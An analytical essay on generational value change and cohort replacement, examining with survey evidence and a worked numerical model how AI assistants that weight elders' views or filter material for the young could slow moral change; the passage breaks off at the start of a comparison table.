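# Generational value change and AI systems that defer to elders

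## What cohort replacement is and how an AI could defer to elders

Cohort replacement is the change in a population's average view that results when older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Suppose that over ten years a tenth of a country's adults die and an equal number come of age. If 20 per cent of those who died approved of marriage across religious lines, and 70 per cent of the newcomers do, approval among all adults rises by five percentage points, even if no survivor changes their mind. Within-cohort change, by contrast, happens when people already in the population revise their opinions. In most societies both happen at once, in proportions that vary by topic.

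Young people now ask AI systems, as well as parents and teachers, about marriage, faith and family. A system that treated the judgement of older authorities as final might slow the part of moral change that depends on young people thinking differently from their elders.

### Cohorts and the history of the idea

A cohort is a group of people born at about the same time. Demographers also use the word more loosely. Carter, in *Cohorts*, lists marriage, school and migration cohorts, but in research on attitudes the word nearly always means a birth cohort. The boundaries between cohorts are arbitrary, and Hardy and Willson point out in *Cohort Change* that two people born on consecutive days can fall into different ones. They also note that migration changes a population's membership just as births and deaths do. Researchers can forecast cohort replacement. According to *Demographic Metabolism*,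 an essay that proposes a general theory of how societies change, they can use standard models of population dynamics to project the changes that result from it.

The sociologist Karl Mannheim set out the underlying idea in a 1928 essay. He imagined a society in which one generation lived forever and had no successors. Its members would have to learn to forget, he argued, because they would keep fitting new events into a framework built from their earliest experiences. In real societies, people die and newcomers replace them, which substitutes for forgetting. The newcomers meet the inherited culture for the first time, keeping some of it and dropping the rest. Mannheim called this meeting "fresh contact". In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965, reprinted in 1985), the demographer Norman Ryder described a "demographic metabolism" by which a society outlives its members.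 He saw each year's new cohort as both a possible threat to stability and an opportunity for transformation. In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart used surveys from six countries to argue that changed conditions of upbringing seemed to be altering the basic priorities of whole generations.

Inglehart's *Changing Values among Western Publics 1970–2006* distinguishes "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, from "post-materialists", who put autonomy and self-expression first. In 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by twelve to one among people aged 65 or older, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25. But a gap between old and young in a single year's survey does not show that cohort replacement is under way, because the young might grow out of their views.

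### Age, period and cohort effects

An age effect comes with a stage of life. Most people need reading glasses by their fifties, whatever year they were born. A period effect reaches people of all ages at once, as the switch to video calls did in 2020. A cohort effect is shared by people born around the same time and stays with them as they grow older. Someone who learned to weigh flour in ounces as a child may still do it at seventy, while a grandchild who learned in grams never does.

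Commentary about generations often mistakes age effects for cohort effects. Members of a cohort share the experiences of their own time, but Crooked Timber's *Pew quits the generation game* (2023) adds that they also have much in common with earlier and later generations at the same age. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* gives an example from a January 2020 survey, in which the two youngest adult generations of Americans were more likely than their elders to want the government to do more to solve problems. They may keep that view for life, or they may become more conservative as they age.

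The effects of age, birth year and current year are hard to separate because age equals the current year minus the year of birth, so any two of the three fix the third. Comparing people aged 25 and 65 in 2020 also means comparing people born in 1995 and 1955. Following the 1995 cohort until 2060 holds the birth year constant, but by then the people are older and the world has also changed. Hardy and Willson report the sociologist Norval Glenn's warning that statistical technique alone cannot separate these effects. Researchers have to bring in an assumption from outside the data, for instance that a certain attitude does not change with age.

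Inglehart assumed that a person's basic values mostly reflect conditions before adulthood, so that values "change mainly through intergenerational population replacement". Looking back after 35 years, he judged that the changes he had predicted had occurred, citing the trends themselves, cohort analysis, and comparisons of rich and poor countries. Others accepted the gap between cohorts but disputed its cause. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security while people were growing up had no significant effect on their later values. Education explained why younger cohorts scored higher on postmaterialism, and the economy mattered only through conditions at the time of the interview. On their account, replacement would still move the average, because better-schooled cohorts succeed less-schooled ones. But parents and authorities have more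 control over schooling than anyone has over a continent's prosperity, so this account leaves them more room to influence how values change.

### The impressionable years

Cohort replacement can change a society's values only if people keep many of the beliefs they form when young. The best-known explanation for why they would is the impressionable-years hypothesis. *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (Visser and Krosnick, 1998) describes it as the view that core attitudes form in late adolescence and early adulthood, when people first vote, take full-time work and deal with institutions outside the home, and then stay largely unchanged. On this view, openness to change falls sharply after this period and remains low. Competing hypotheses hold that openness declines gradually throughout life, or that it drops in middle age and rises again in old age.

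Most studies that re-interviewed the same people and corrected for measurement error found that attitudes were least stable between 18 and 25, which favours the impressionable years hypothesis. But young adults may change their views more often because more happens to them, not because they are more open to change. Visser and Krosnick therefore put the same challenge to people of every age. In one of their studies, interviewers telephoned 1,511 American adults, described an imaginary war and asked whether the United States should send troops. They then asked whether the person would change their mind if the United Nations recommended the opposite. Forty-six per cent said they would. Willingness was highest among the youngest. In the fitted curve it was lowest at about 62 and then rose, though the rise was only marginally significant. From this and two further studies, Visser and Krosnick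 concluded that people are more open to change in early and late adulthood than in the middle.

A telephone answer about a hypothetical war is very different from a conviction about whom one's daughter may marry. The result is stronger evidence that young people are open to change, which other methods also find, than that old people are. Still, it is a reason not to treat an old person's opinion as fixed.

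*Generational Imprinting* (Keskintürk, 2026) proposes that early views might last because young people have few existing thoughts about most public issues, so a new thought has little competition and can become their usual way of seeing an issue. It proposes that new thoughts fade in older people because they already have many. The paper tests this on non-Hispanic white Americans' attitudes towards the police, using three national surveys that ran from 2016 to 2024. After a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, younger people turned strongly against the police, while older people's views changed less and tended to drift back.

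In the same data, young Democrats and Independents accounted for almost all of the shift, and the cohort ended up divided along party lines, which is a reason to be careful about treating "the young" as one group. Cohort replacement can make a society either stricter or more permissive. Keskintürk quotes Ryder's caution that new cohorts bring a potential for change "without specification of its content or direction". Mannheim made a similar point about the Germany of his day, where he found ageing liberals more progressive than some of the student associations.

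### Elders, gatekeepers and deference

An elder is an older person whose community grants them authority over its values or knowledge, such as a sixty-year-old woman whom villagers ask to settle their quarrels. An eighty-year-old man whom nobody consults is not an elder. Elders need not hold traditional opinions. Mannheim observed that a new generation's attitudes often begin with older people who are isolated among their contemporaries.

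An elder's authority over knowledge differs from authority over values. In some communities elders decide who may tell a particular story and to whom, and they may also decide who can marry whom. An AI system that leaves a story to the family that owns it barely limits a young listener's freedom to think about marriage. If it treats an elder's ruling on marriage as final, it affects the moral attitude directly. The two kinds of authority are harder to separate when the restricted story also teaches the rules of marriage, or when elders declare a subject such as contraception to be restricted knowledge.

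A gatekeeper is a person or body that decides, on a community's behalf, what others may see, learn or say. Some elders are gatekeepers, but many are not. Gatekeepers also include people who are not elders, such as a thirty-year-old administrator who runs a religious school's internet filter.

An AI system defers to elders when it treats their judgement as settling what it says, shows or does, whatever the user goes on to ask or argue. A system that only consults elders, or reports their view prominently alongside others, is not deferring to them.

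A system can learn to defer to elders without any written instruction to do so. Developers train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust it with feedback, often by asking people to compare possible answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. If a community's elders supply or approve the texts, or compare the answers, the model learns to produce what they would endorse. It will tend to do so for every user, and no on-screen setting shows this. After the elders die, their ratings keep shaping answers until someone retrains the model. Stored ratings also don't change in response to argument, as a living elder's views can. Mannheim thought that pupils educate their teachers as well as the other way round, and Visser and Krosnick's results leave room for changes of mind late in life.

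Leaders can also set rules for a model that is already in use. An organisation that offers an AI assistant normally gives it standing instructions, which apply in every conversation and may never be visible to users. A tribal council or a mosque committee could instruct its assistant to give only the approved answer on marriage, or to send all such questions to a named authority. These instructions are easier to inspect than training and far easier to reverse, if the leaders agree.

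Parents and schools have narrower control, limited to the young person's own account. They may switch off certain subjects or features, which some current products partly allow. Their authority comes from responsibility for a minor, and it usually ends at about 18. In the studies of attitude stability, attitudes are least settled between 18 and 25, so account controls tend to end as those years begin, while training and community rules still apply.

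### Weighting and filtering

Deference could affect generational change through weighting or filtering. In weighting, an AI counts elders' views for more than their share of the population in what it treats as the community's values. In filtering, it withholds from young people ideas or information that gatekeepers disapprove of.

An invented case shows both weighting and filtering. A valley community of two thousand adults commissions an assistant that speaks its language. People over 65 are a fifth of the adults, but the nine elders on the council rate all the practice answers because they speak the language best and have the time. Most of these elders think members should marry within the valley, while most adults under thirty disagree. When a newly arrived health worker asks what people here think about marrying outsiders, the assistant replies that the community does not accept it. This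 answer is a result of weighting, because only the elders rated the practice answers. A week later, a sixteen-year-old girl asks for accounts by couples who married out. Several exist, but the assistant filters them out because the council has told the developer to keep them from anyone under eighteen. It suggests that she talk to an elder instead.

Filtering and weighting affect cohort replacement at different points. Replacement shifts the average view only when the people who arrive think differently from those who leave, and filtering could shrink that difference by keeping the girl from material that might have shaped her view. Weighting leaves her view alone, at least at first, but it misleads other people about what the valley thinks, so the health worker may now advise couples as if everyone there agreed. This can affect the young as well, since a girl who hears that everybody disapproves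 may keep her doubts to herself or give them up. The size of these effects depends largely on how heavily young people rely on the assistant. A girl with cousins in the city and her own phone may hardly notice what it leaves out.

The worry about such a system combines a causal claim, that deference slows change in moral attitudes, with an ethical claim, that slower change would be bad. The two need separate answers. Someone could expect the valley's assistant to slow change and be glad of it, believing that the young are about to discard something valuable. Someone else could doubt that the assistant has any effect on the valley's attitudes and still object on the girl's behalf, because she asked a fair question and did not get an answer. No published study appears to have tested the causal claim directly, so an answer has to start from survey evidence on how moral attitudes change.

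## What surveys show about how moral attitudes change

In 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. Many opponents may have changed their minds, or they may have died while younger people who had never objected took their place.

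The worry about AI systems that defer to elders depends on how much moral change happens because younger generations replace older ones. If adults readily revise their views throughout life, they can still accept at forty an idea that a filter kept from them at sixteen. The ideas people encounter when young matter much more if adults rarely change their minds.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

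Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned these two possibilities into equations. Suppose an interviewer asks the same woman every two years whether a mother with a job can be as close to her children as one who stays at home. On the active updating model, she starts from what she said last time:

this answer = last answer + new influence (yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ)

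If a colleague's happy family moves her from "disagree" to "agree", then "agree" is her starting point at the next interview, and she stays there until something else moves her. On the settled dispositions model, she starts each time from a baseline that she formed before the study began:

this answer = fixed baseline + passing influence (yₜ = U + vₜ)

The colleague may still sway her this year, but two years later the influence has worn off and her answer has moved back towards the baseline.

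A settled disposition need not be a strong conviction. Someone who has never thought about working mothers and answers more or less at random also fits the model, because their answers scatter around an unchanging average. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, stress that people with settled opinions may answer differently from one interview to the next, though the differences don't last.

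Two interviews cannot tell the models apart, since a person who has changed for good looks the same as a person who has wavered. A third interview can. Suppose the woman says "disagree" in 2008 and "agree" in 2010. If she has updated, her 2010 answer is the best guide to what she will say in 2012, and her 2008 answer adds nothing. If she has only wavered, either answer could be the odd one out, so the best guess lies midway between them. Kiley and Vaisey's test combines the two predictions:

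predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β reflects how predictable people's answers are. φ (phi), the weight on the second answer, matters most. If dispositions are settled, φ should be 0.5, which gives both earlier answers equal weight. Lasting change pushes φ towards 1.

### What the American panels found

Kiley and Vaisey ran this test on 183 GSS questions about attitudes and habits. The GSS had asked three groups of adults these questions between 2006 and 2014, interviewing each group three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of active updating on 75 of the questions (about 40 per cent) and little on most of the others. Most of the φ estimates were between 0.5 and 0.6.

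Kiley and Vaisey give the example of a question about whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all of them had merely wavered, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This count is somewhat too low, because some lasting converts would also be among the expected 129. If every convert held firm and everyone else split evenly, there would have been about 37 converts, which is still under 2 per cent of the sample. φ was higher for this question than for three-quarters of the others.

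By their method of counting, the share of people who made a lasting change was below 1 per cent on most questions and no higher than 5 per cent on any. But if 1 per cent of people change every two years, and they are different people each time, up to a fifth of the population will have changed after forty years. How far this moves the average depends on whether they mostly change in the same direction.

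The subjects on which adults changed least include many that elders care about. Adults did not update their views on more than half of the questions about gender, family, race, sex and civil liberties, which suggests that most people had settled these matters by 18, the youngest age the GSS interviews. National opinion on legalising marijuana shifted a great deal in those years while individuals changed little, so Kiley and Vaisey attribute the shift mainly to replacement. Adults did revise their views on all six questions about gay rights. They also revised them on a few less prominent questions, including whether premarital sex is wrong and whether children should obey adults or think for themselves, although only a small number of people did.

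Age made less difference than the impressionable-years hypothesis suggests. Of the 108 questions with some updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference between younger and older people. Younger people updated more on most of those 22. On some, including whether most people can be trusted and whether one is liberal or conservative, people over 30 showed no sign of updating. But older people updated more on eight questions. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have no reason to think about until their own parents are old.

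Kiley and Vaisey's method probably understates lasting change. Misheard questions and careless answers look like wavering, so they pull φ towards 0.5. The test also misses any shift that moves the whole population by the same amount, because the constant α absorbs it. Vaisey and Kiley's 2021 paper used a different method, which fits all three of a respondent's answers, and tested each question in each panel separately. Of 536 tests, 71 per cent favoured settled dispositions, 16 per cent favoured active updating, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions, on reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars, showed updating in all three panels.

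The two papers draw on the same interviews, so their agreement is better evidence about the statistics than about people. The 2021 paper also found that answers to most questions were compatible with no change in the population's average over the four years. Adults who keep their opinions when little is happening might still revise them when their society is arguing about a subject every day. Observing that would require data from a longer period.

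### Sensitive subjects in eight countries

Researchers for the World Values Survey have asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. They interview a new sample each time, so they can follow cohorts but not individuals. A 2024 analysis tracked cohorts' answers to 56 questions in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States, using surveys up to 2020. The questions ranged from whether imagination is a desirable quality in a child to whether euthanasia can be justified.

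For each question, the analysts fitted two statistical models. The first predicted a person's answer from year of birth alone, as if nobody changed their mind after youth. The second added the year of the interview and let each cohort drift in its own direction. The analysts defined τ (tau) as the variation in answers that the first model explained divided by the variation that the second explained. A τ near 1 means that birth year alone explains answers almost as well as birth year and interview year together, the pattern that replacement produces. A low τ means that cohorts changed as they grew older. In made-up data, τ was 0.98 when cohorts differed and never changed, 0.72 when they differed and also changed, and 0.07 when they all started alike and moved together.

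Opinion on most questions moved little in four decades. To find out whether sensitive subjects change differently, the analysts asked 802 people across the eight countries how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide ranked among the hardest to discuss in most countries. Sensitive subjects had not changed reliably more or less than others, but more of their change came through cohort replacement. The difference was modest, with τ rising by about 0.15 for each standard deviation of sensitivity. The questions on which change came mostly from within cohorts were usually about confidence in institutions or bringing up children.

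Sensitive beliefs may be so central to how people see the world that they will not reconsider them. Or people may avoid the subject and so never learn that their neighbours have begun to think differently. If silence is the reason, an assistant that presents the elders' opinion as the community's would make the problem worse by misinforming people about what their neighbours think. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. It also does not cover India, China or any Muslim-majority country, so the finding may not hold in many of the communities where elders have the most say over marriage and faith.

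### Attitudes to homosexuality

Attitudes toward same-sex relationships are the clearest case of adults changing their minds. In the GSS, the share of Americans who thought sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, used almost 40,000 interviews to divide this rise between cohort replacement and within-cohort change.

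Their method, which the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh devised, estimates two slopes. The first is the yearly change in acceptance among people born in the same year. Between 2002 and 2018 it was 1.31 percentage points a year, or 21 points of within-cohort change over the 16 years. The second is the difference in acceptance for each later year of birth among people interviewed at the same time. It was 0.56 points in the same period, and the average adult's year of birth moved forward by nearly 15 years, so replacement contributed about 8 points. The table gives the results for each period in percentage points, with the share of the total in brackets.

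| Period | Total change | Within-cohort change | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 (−131%) | +4.8 (137%) |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 (57%) | +4.9 (29%) |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 (79%) | +8.2 (31%) |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 (58%) | +17.4 (37%) |

The two parts do not add up exactly to the total because straight lines only approximate the path of opinion. The percentages mean very little for the years to 1991, when the total hardly moved, so the points are more informative. Replacement raised acceptance in every period, by between a quarter and half a percentage point a year. Within-cohort change went from slightly negative to more than a point a year. The national figure barely moved in the years to 1991 because existing adults became slightly less accepting, which offset the arrival of more accepting cohorts.

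Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest several reasons why adults' attitudes to same-sex relationships changed after 1991. Campaigners and the press came to treat the subject more as a matter of civil rights than of religious morality. More gay men and lesbians came out to friends and relatives, and states began to allow same-sex marriage, starting with Massachusetts. The decomposition cannot show how much each of these contributed, or whether any did. Kiley and Vaisey also attribute the exception to the prominence of gay rights, and add that a public can give this much attention to only a few subjects at once. If they are right, attitudes on most moral questions will keep changing slowly, through generational replacement, until one of those questions becomes a public argument. Gatekeepers who kept a subject out of public discussion could therefore slow changes in adults' views as well as young people's.

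The eight-country analysis gives attitudes to homosexuality a fairly high τ in most countries, about 0.67 in the United States. This is compatible with Kranjac and Wagmiller's shares, which concern the movement of the average. τ reflects how well birth year accounts for differences between all the people interviewed, who may have been born seventy years apart. Birth year can be a good guide to who accepts same-sex relationships even when conversions have done more to raise the average.

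Neither method fully separates the effects of age, period and cohort. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's decomposition, the replacement column mixes the effects of birth year and age, and the within-cohort column mixes the effects of age and current events. The table does not show whether the decline within cohorts before 1991 came from aging or from the social climate of the 1980s.

When Kranjac and Wagmiller allowed for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views, family structure, region and ethnic make-up, the contribution of cohort replacement fell by 46 per cent over the whole period and by 60 to 70 per cent within the separate periods. So part of what looks like a cohort's own outlook goes along with longer schooling and lower religious attendance, much as Duch and Taylor argued about post-materialism. Parents and religious leaders have some influence over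 both schooling and attendance.

### Change in later life

In *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) tested the belief that old people are rigid by comparing attitude change within cohorts at ages 18 to 39 with change within cohorts at 60 and over. The attitudes concerned the roles of women and black Americans, the civil liberties of groups such as atheists and homosexuals, and private matters such as the right to die. The data covered 46,510 Americans in 25 surveys between 1972 and 2004, according to *Aging Liberally*, an article from the University of Vermont, where two of the researchers taught. Attitudes changed in both age groups, but they changed more in the older one, most often towards greater tolerance.

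The Wilson Quarterly (2008) points out exceptions on premarital sex and divorce, where older Americans, like younger ones, became more conservative. It also notes that many older Americans started from far more conservative positions, which left them more room to move. A gap between old and young can therefore persist while both move the same way. The GSS also draws a new sample each time, so some of the apparent change in a cohort past sixty may reflect who was still alive to answer. Even so, the finding is another reason not to treat an elder's stored ratings as permanent. A council member who condemned mixed marriages at 62 may see them differently at 75, perhaps after the birth of a mixed-race grandchild.

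Studies that follow the same individuals for longer than the GSS panels also find lasting change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Philipp Lersch used 428 measures of attitudes and values from six long-running panel studies in five countries. He found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, partly depending on their earlier experiences. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year. People in younger cohorts varied more in how they changed.

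Lersch seems to disagree with Kiley and Vaisey because they ask different questions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes disagreements of this kind to researchers' habit of testing whether people change without measuring how much. It covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and finds that change within a person's life is common but generally small. In the United States, such change is less common among college graduates than among people without a degree. Longer schooling may help set a cohort apart in youth, but on this evidence it does not make people more likely to change later.

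A change that is small compared with the differences between people can still matter for a society's average. Suppose adults rate the acceptability of divorce from 0 to 10, and everyone's rating then rises by half a point. The spread of opinion stays as wide and nearly everyone keeps their place in it, but the average rises by half a point without any generational replacement. So evidence that individuals' views are mostly stable does not prove that replacement drives most moral change. That evidence does make replacement the better starting assumption for subjects that have not become publicly contested, especially sensitive ones. When a subject is publicly contested, adults changing their minds can move the average faster than replacement could.

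### The direction of change

Generational replacement moves a society's average towards the views of its younger cohorts, whatever those views are. In 2026 analyses of the US General Social Survey (GSS), the data scientist Downey found that opposition to letting doctors end the life of an incurably ill patient who asks for it fell from more than 40 per cent in the earliest cohorts to about 20 per cent among people born in 2006. Replacement accounts for the whole decline, and once he adjusts for it, opposition has generally risen since 1990. Downey conjectures that the laws in force when people are young shape their moral views, so those who grow up after a practice becomes legal see it as less wrong.

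His other example is trust. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted rose slightly from the cohorts born in the 1900s to those born in the 1940s. It then fell by about 30 percentage points over the next sixty years of births, with almost no change within cohorts. The shares who think others would try to be fair or helpful fell by similar or larger amounts. New cohorts are therefore making the country less trusting, and someone who valued the old level of trust would have reason to welcome anything that passed the elders' outlook on to the young. Downey's models do not estimate the effects of ageing separately, so in both examples a different model might divide the change differently between cohort and period.

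After the 2024 presidential election, people began to dispute whether the youngest American adults were more liberal than their elders. Shortly before the election, the Harvard Youth Poll had found that voters aged 18 to 24 called themselves more conservative than voters a few years older did. *The very youngest voters* (AllSides, 2024), an article on the news site AllSides, reports that the shift appeared in both sexes but was stronger among men, more of whom now identified as conservative than as liberal. In 2025, according to AllSides (2025), the Democratic data analyst David Shor claimed that young people could be the most conservative generation in 50 or 60 years. He pointed out that white men aged 75 had been more likely to vote for the Democrat, Kamala Harris, than white men aged 20.

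Shor's comparison of the very young with the very old is the relevant one for cohort replacement, because the very young are entering the adult population and the very old will soon leave it. If 18-year-olds are slightly more conservative than 28-year-olds but far more liberal than 80-year-olds, replacement still makes the country more liberal, but more slowly than before. If Shor's figures are accurate, replacement would make the white male vote more conservative.

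Surveys of moral attitudes give a different picture from votes. *Partisanship, Ideology, and Young Americans*, by the polling organisation PRRI, followed young adults from 2013 to 2024 and found that young men had become more Republican but showed no sign of becoming more conservative. In a 2026 poll for The Argument's *The bros are more liberal than you think*, men under 45 tended to hold more liberal views than older men, and younger men were more progressive than men of the two preceding generations on every question about changing gender norms. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, used a 2024 survey of more than 60,000 Americans and found that Generation Z is, on average, more progressive on race than millennials.

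The evidence on young men and young women is just as mixed. The Survey Center on American Life's *2024 Election Edition* (2024) cites a *Wall Street Journal* calculation that the gap between young male and female voters widened from 17 points in 2020 to 31 in 2024. The 31-point figure probably compares winning margins, because the same article puts the gap in Donald Trump's share of the vote at 16 points. But when The Argument pooled more than 13,000 responses collected since August 2025, the gap between men and women in how many called themselves conservative was smaller in Generation Z than in older generations.

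PRRI's figures suggest that the average for young women conceals differences between racial and ethnic groups. Between 2013 and 2024, the share calling themselves conservative fell from 27 to 17 per cent among young Hispanic women and from 25 to 13 per cent among young Black women, but changed little among young white women. Young Black women moved largely towards calling themselves moderate. Women have traditionally been more religious than men, but that pattern seems to have reversed. Survey Center on American Life's *Our Most Intriguing and Startling Survey Findings of 2024* (2024) cites a 2023 survey in which 39 per cent of Generation Z women had no religious affiliation, compared with 34 per cent of the men. If a religious community loses its young women faster than its young men, its average opinion will change through departures as well as deaths.

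Most of these surveys cover a single country at one point in a turbulent few years, so they cannot show whether today's young adults will keep their views. In Kiley and Vaisey's panels, lasting changes in whether people thought of themselves as liberal or conservative occurred only up to about the age of 30. If that still holds, an American who was 18 at the 2024 election may not settle on a political identity until about 2036.

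## How weighting and filtering would change the pace, worked in numbers

In an imaginary country, everyone comes of age at 20 and dies at 80. Its adults form six ten-year cohorts of equal size, and a pollster asks them whether a daughter may marry without her father's consent. Among people in their seventies, 20 per cent say yes. The share rises by ten points with each younger cohort, to 70 per cent among people in their twenties, and the average is 45 per cent. These numbers are invented and are not a forecast for any real society, but they can show how much weighting and filtering could slow change and which quantities matter most.

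Suppose that nobody changes their mind and that each new cohort enters ten points above the last. After ten years the oldest cohort has died and newcomers have arrived at 80 per cent, so the average moves as follows:

change in the average = (support among newcomers − support among those who died) ÷ 6 = (80 − 20) ÷ 6 = 10 points

The average keeps rising by ten points a decade for as long as the pattern holds.

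Real populations come close to some of these simplifications. The post-materialist values that Inglehart measured in 1970 formed a similar staircase. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, examined 178 items from the General Social Survey and concluded that cohort replacement was by far the strongest driver of change. The average age of American adults barely changed between 1972 and 2008, so ageing could not move the average response, while the average year of birth advanced steadily. His method cannot estimate the effect of events that reach everyone at once, so it supports the example's steady replacement better than its assumption that adults never change.

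### Weighting without influence

Suppose the country's AI assistant treats the views of the two oldest cohorts as the society's values. It reports that 25 per cent of people would let the daughter decide, the average of 20 and 30. The true figure is 45 per cent, and it was last 25 per cent two decades ago. Ten years later, the assistant reports 35 per cent when the true figure is 55. Its answers are always twenty years out of date, but the difference between them still gives the right pace of change.

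If nobody's opinion depends on the assistant, the population's opinions still change as fast as before, but the wrong figure harms people who act on it, like the health worker in the valley.

### Weighting with influence

The pace changes only if the assistant affects what newcomers believe. Let λ (lambda) be the fraction of the way that it pulls them from the view they would otherwise have held towards its own position:

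newcomers = (1 − λ) × (youngest adults + 10) + λ × AI's position

With λ at 0.2 and the assistant at 25 per cent, newcomers enter at 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 25 = 69 per cent instead of 80. Eleven in every hundred reject a norm they would otherwise have accepted, and the new cohort is slightly less supportive than the one before it.

To find the long-run pace, suppose that change settles down to g points a decade, so that neighbouring cohorts stand g points apart. Let L be the number of cohorts by which the assistant's position trails the youngest adults. Its position is then the youngest adults' support minus gL. Putting this into the equation above, and subtracting the youngest adults' support from both sides, gives:

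g = 10(1 − λ) − λgL

Collecting the terms in g gives:

g = 10(1 − λ) ÷ (1 + λL)

The numerator shrinks because newcomers give less weight to their own step forward, and the denominator grows because the assistant's position is out of date.

When λ is 0.2 and the assistant mirrors the youngest adults, L is 0 and the pace is 8.0 points a decade. If it mirrors everyone equally, L is 2.5, the average of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the pace is 5.3. If it mirrors the two oldest cohorts, L is 4.5 and the pace is 4.2.

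Most of the slowing therefore has little to do with deference to elders. Representing every adult equally accounts for 4.7 of the 5.8 points lost, or about four-fifths, and giving elders extra weight accounts for the other 1.1. Even an assistant that mirrored people in their twenties would slow change, because their views are one step behind those of the newcomers about to join them. The pace would stay at ten only if the system reflected the newcomers' views as they stood before it influenced them.

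These results depend heavily on λ. At 0.05, the three paces are 9.5, 8.4 and 7.8, and the extra weight given to elders lowers the pace by less than one point. λ stands for a lasting pull over a whole upbringing, whereas experiments measure shifts after a conversation or a few weeks of use.

### A frozen record

So far, the assistant's figure has risen with the panel's, because as each cohort of elders dies, the next replaces it on the panel. If the developers instead consult elders only once and keep using the stored ratings, the assistant stays at 25 per cent permanently.

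Newcomers then stop changing when the assistant's pull exactly cancels their own ten-point step. Setting the newcomers' support equal to that of the youngest adults gives:

final level = 25 + 10(1 − λ) ÷ λ

With λ at 0.2 this is 65 per cent, five points below the youngest adults at the start. New cohorts enter at 69 per cent, then 68, and continue to drift down. The population average still climbs from 45 to 68 per cent over fifty years, because the people dying are less supportive than those arriving. Polls would show support rising throughout that period, even though young people had stopped becoming more supportive in the first decade. The average then slips back towards 65 per cent.

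The final level is well above the assistant's own 25 per cent because every new cohort in the example brings new ideas. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) proves that in a standard model of opinions spreading through a network, where members have no new ideas of their own, a single member who never changes opinion eventually brings everyone else to the same one. If λ is below about 0.12, the new ideas in the example carry newcomers all the way to 100 per cent despite the frozen record. If the developers consulted the two oldest cohorts afresh every twenty years, the long-run pace would be 4.0 points a decade, almost as fast as with a panel that is always current.

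*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tests whether language models can stand in for ordinary people in judging what is legally reasonable. It uses the term "democratic lag" for the gap between the past majority views preserved in training data and present ones. It recommends regular retraining for some uses, and labels showing users when a model's data end.

### How far behind existing models run

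Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, measured this lag in four current models. They asked each model, without mentioning a year, how adults in 40 countries would answer ten World Values Survey questions, then checked which round of the survey the answers most resembled. In the 36 countries where values had moved measurably, the closest round was on average 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest one, depending on the model.

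In the example, a six-year lag behind the whole population raises L from 2.5 to 3.1 and lowers the pace from 5.3 to 4.9 points. That lag matters much less than the fact that the model mirrors all living adults.

The measured lag may be partly an artefact of the test, which can match a model to the latest survey or an earlier one but not a later one, so random error also looks like lag. Three of the four models placed countries further towards tolerance and gender equality than the surveys did. Three also placed them slightly too close to the traditional end of a scale covering religion, obedience and family norms. A model could therefore give more traditional answers than young people do about a father's authority, yet more tolerant answers than the country as a whole about homosexuality.

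*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models matched recent survey rounds best, and suggests that this may be because present-day people rate the models' answers. This partly agrees with what Daryani and colleagues found. The model answers they collected also fitted the newest round best when averaged across countries, and the lag appeared when they matched each country separately. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) used more questions, 408 in 72 countries, and found that undated answers from six models were closest to the newest survey in only 46 to 48 per cent of cases.

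Both teams also found that models understate change. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models in Daryani and colleagues' study reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the change, even when the question named the year. They did worse in the six countries that had reversed direction, reproducing the reversal in only four of 24 cases. Saha and colleagues found that naming a year improved some answers and worsened about as many, although naming the older year helped where opinion had changed most. Models usually got the direction right on large shifts in family and personal life, but only about half the time on democracy and inequality.

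These tests measure how well models describe a population. They show how outdated a model's picture of society is, which is relevant to L, but λ remains unknown.

### Filtering

Filtering reduces the step between each new cohort and the one before it. Suppose gatekeepers have the assistant withhold arguments for the norm and accounts by daughters who chose for themselves, and that this halves the step from ten points to five. The first filtered cohort enters at 75 per cent instead of 80. The average still rises by (75 − 20) ÷ 6 = 9.2 points in the first decade, because most of the change comes from replacing people who grew up long before the filter. The pace then falls by about 0.8 points each decade until it reaches five points in the sixth.

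The table compares this case with the others, using λ = 0.2 wherever the assistant has influence. It does not apply the limit at 100 per cent.

| Points gained by the average | 1st decade | 3rd decade | 6th decade | Long run |
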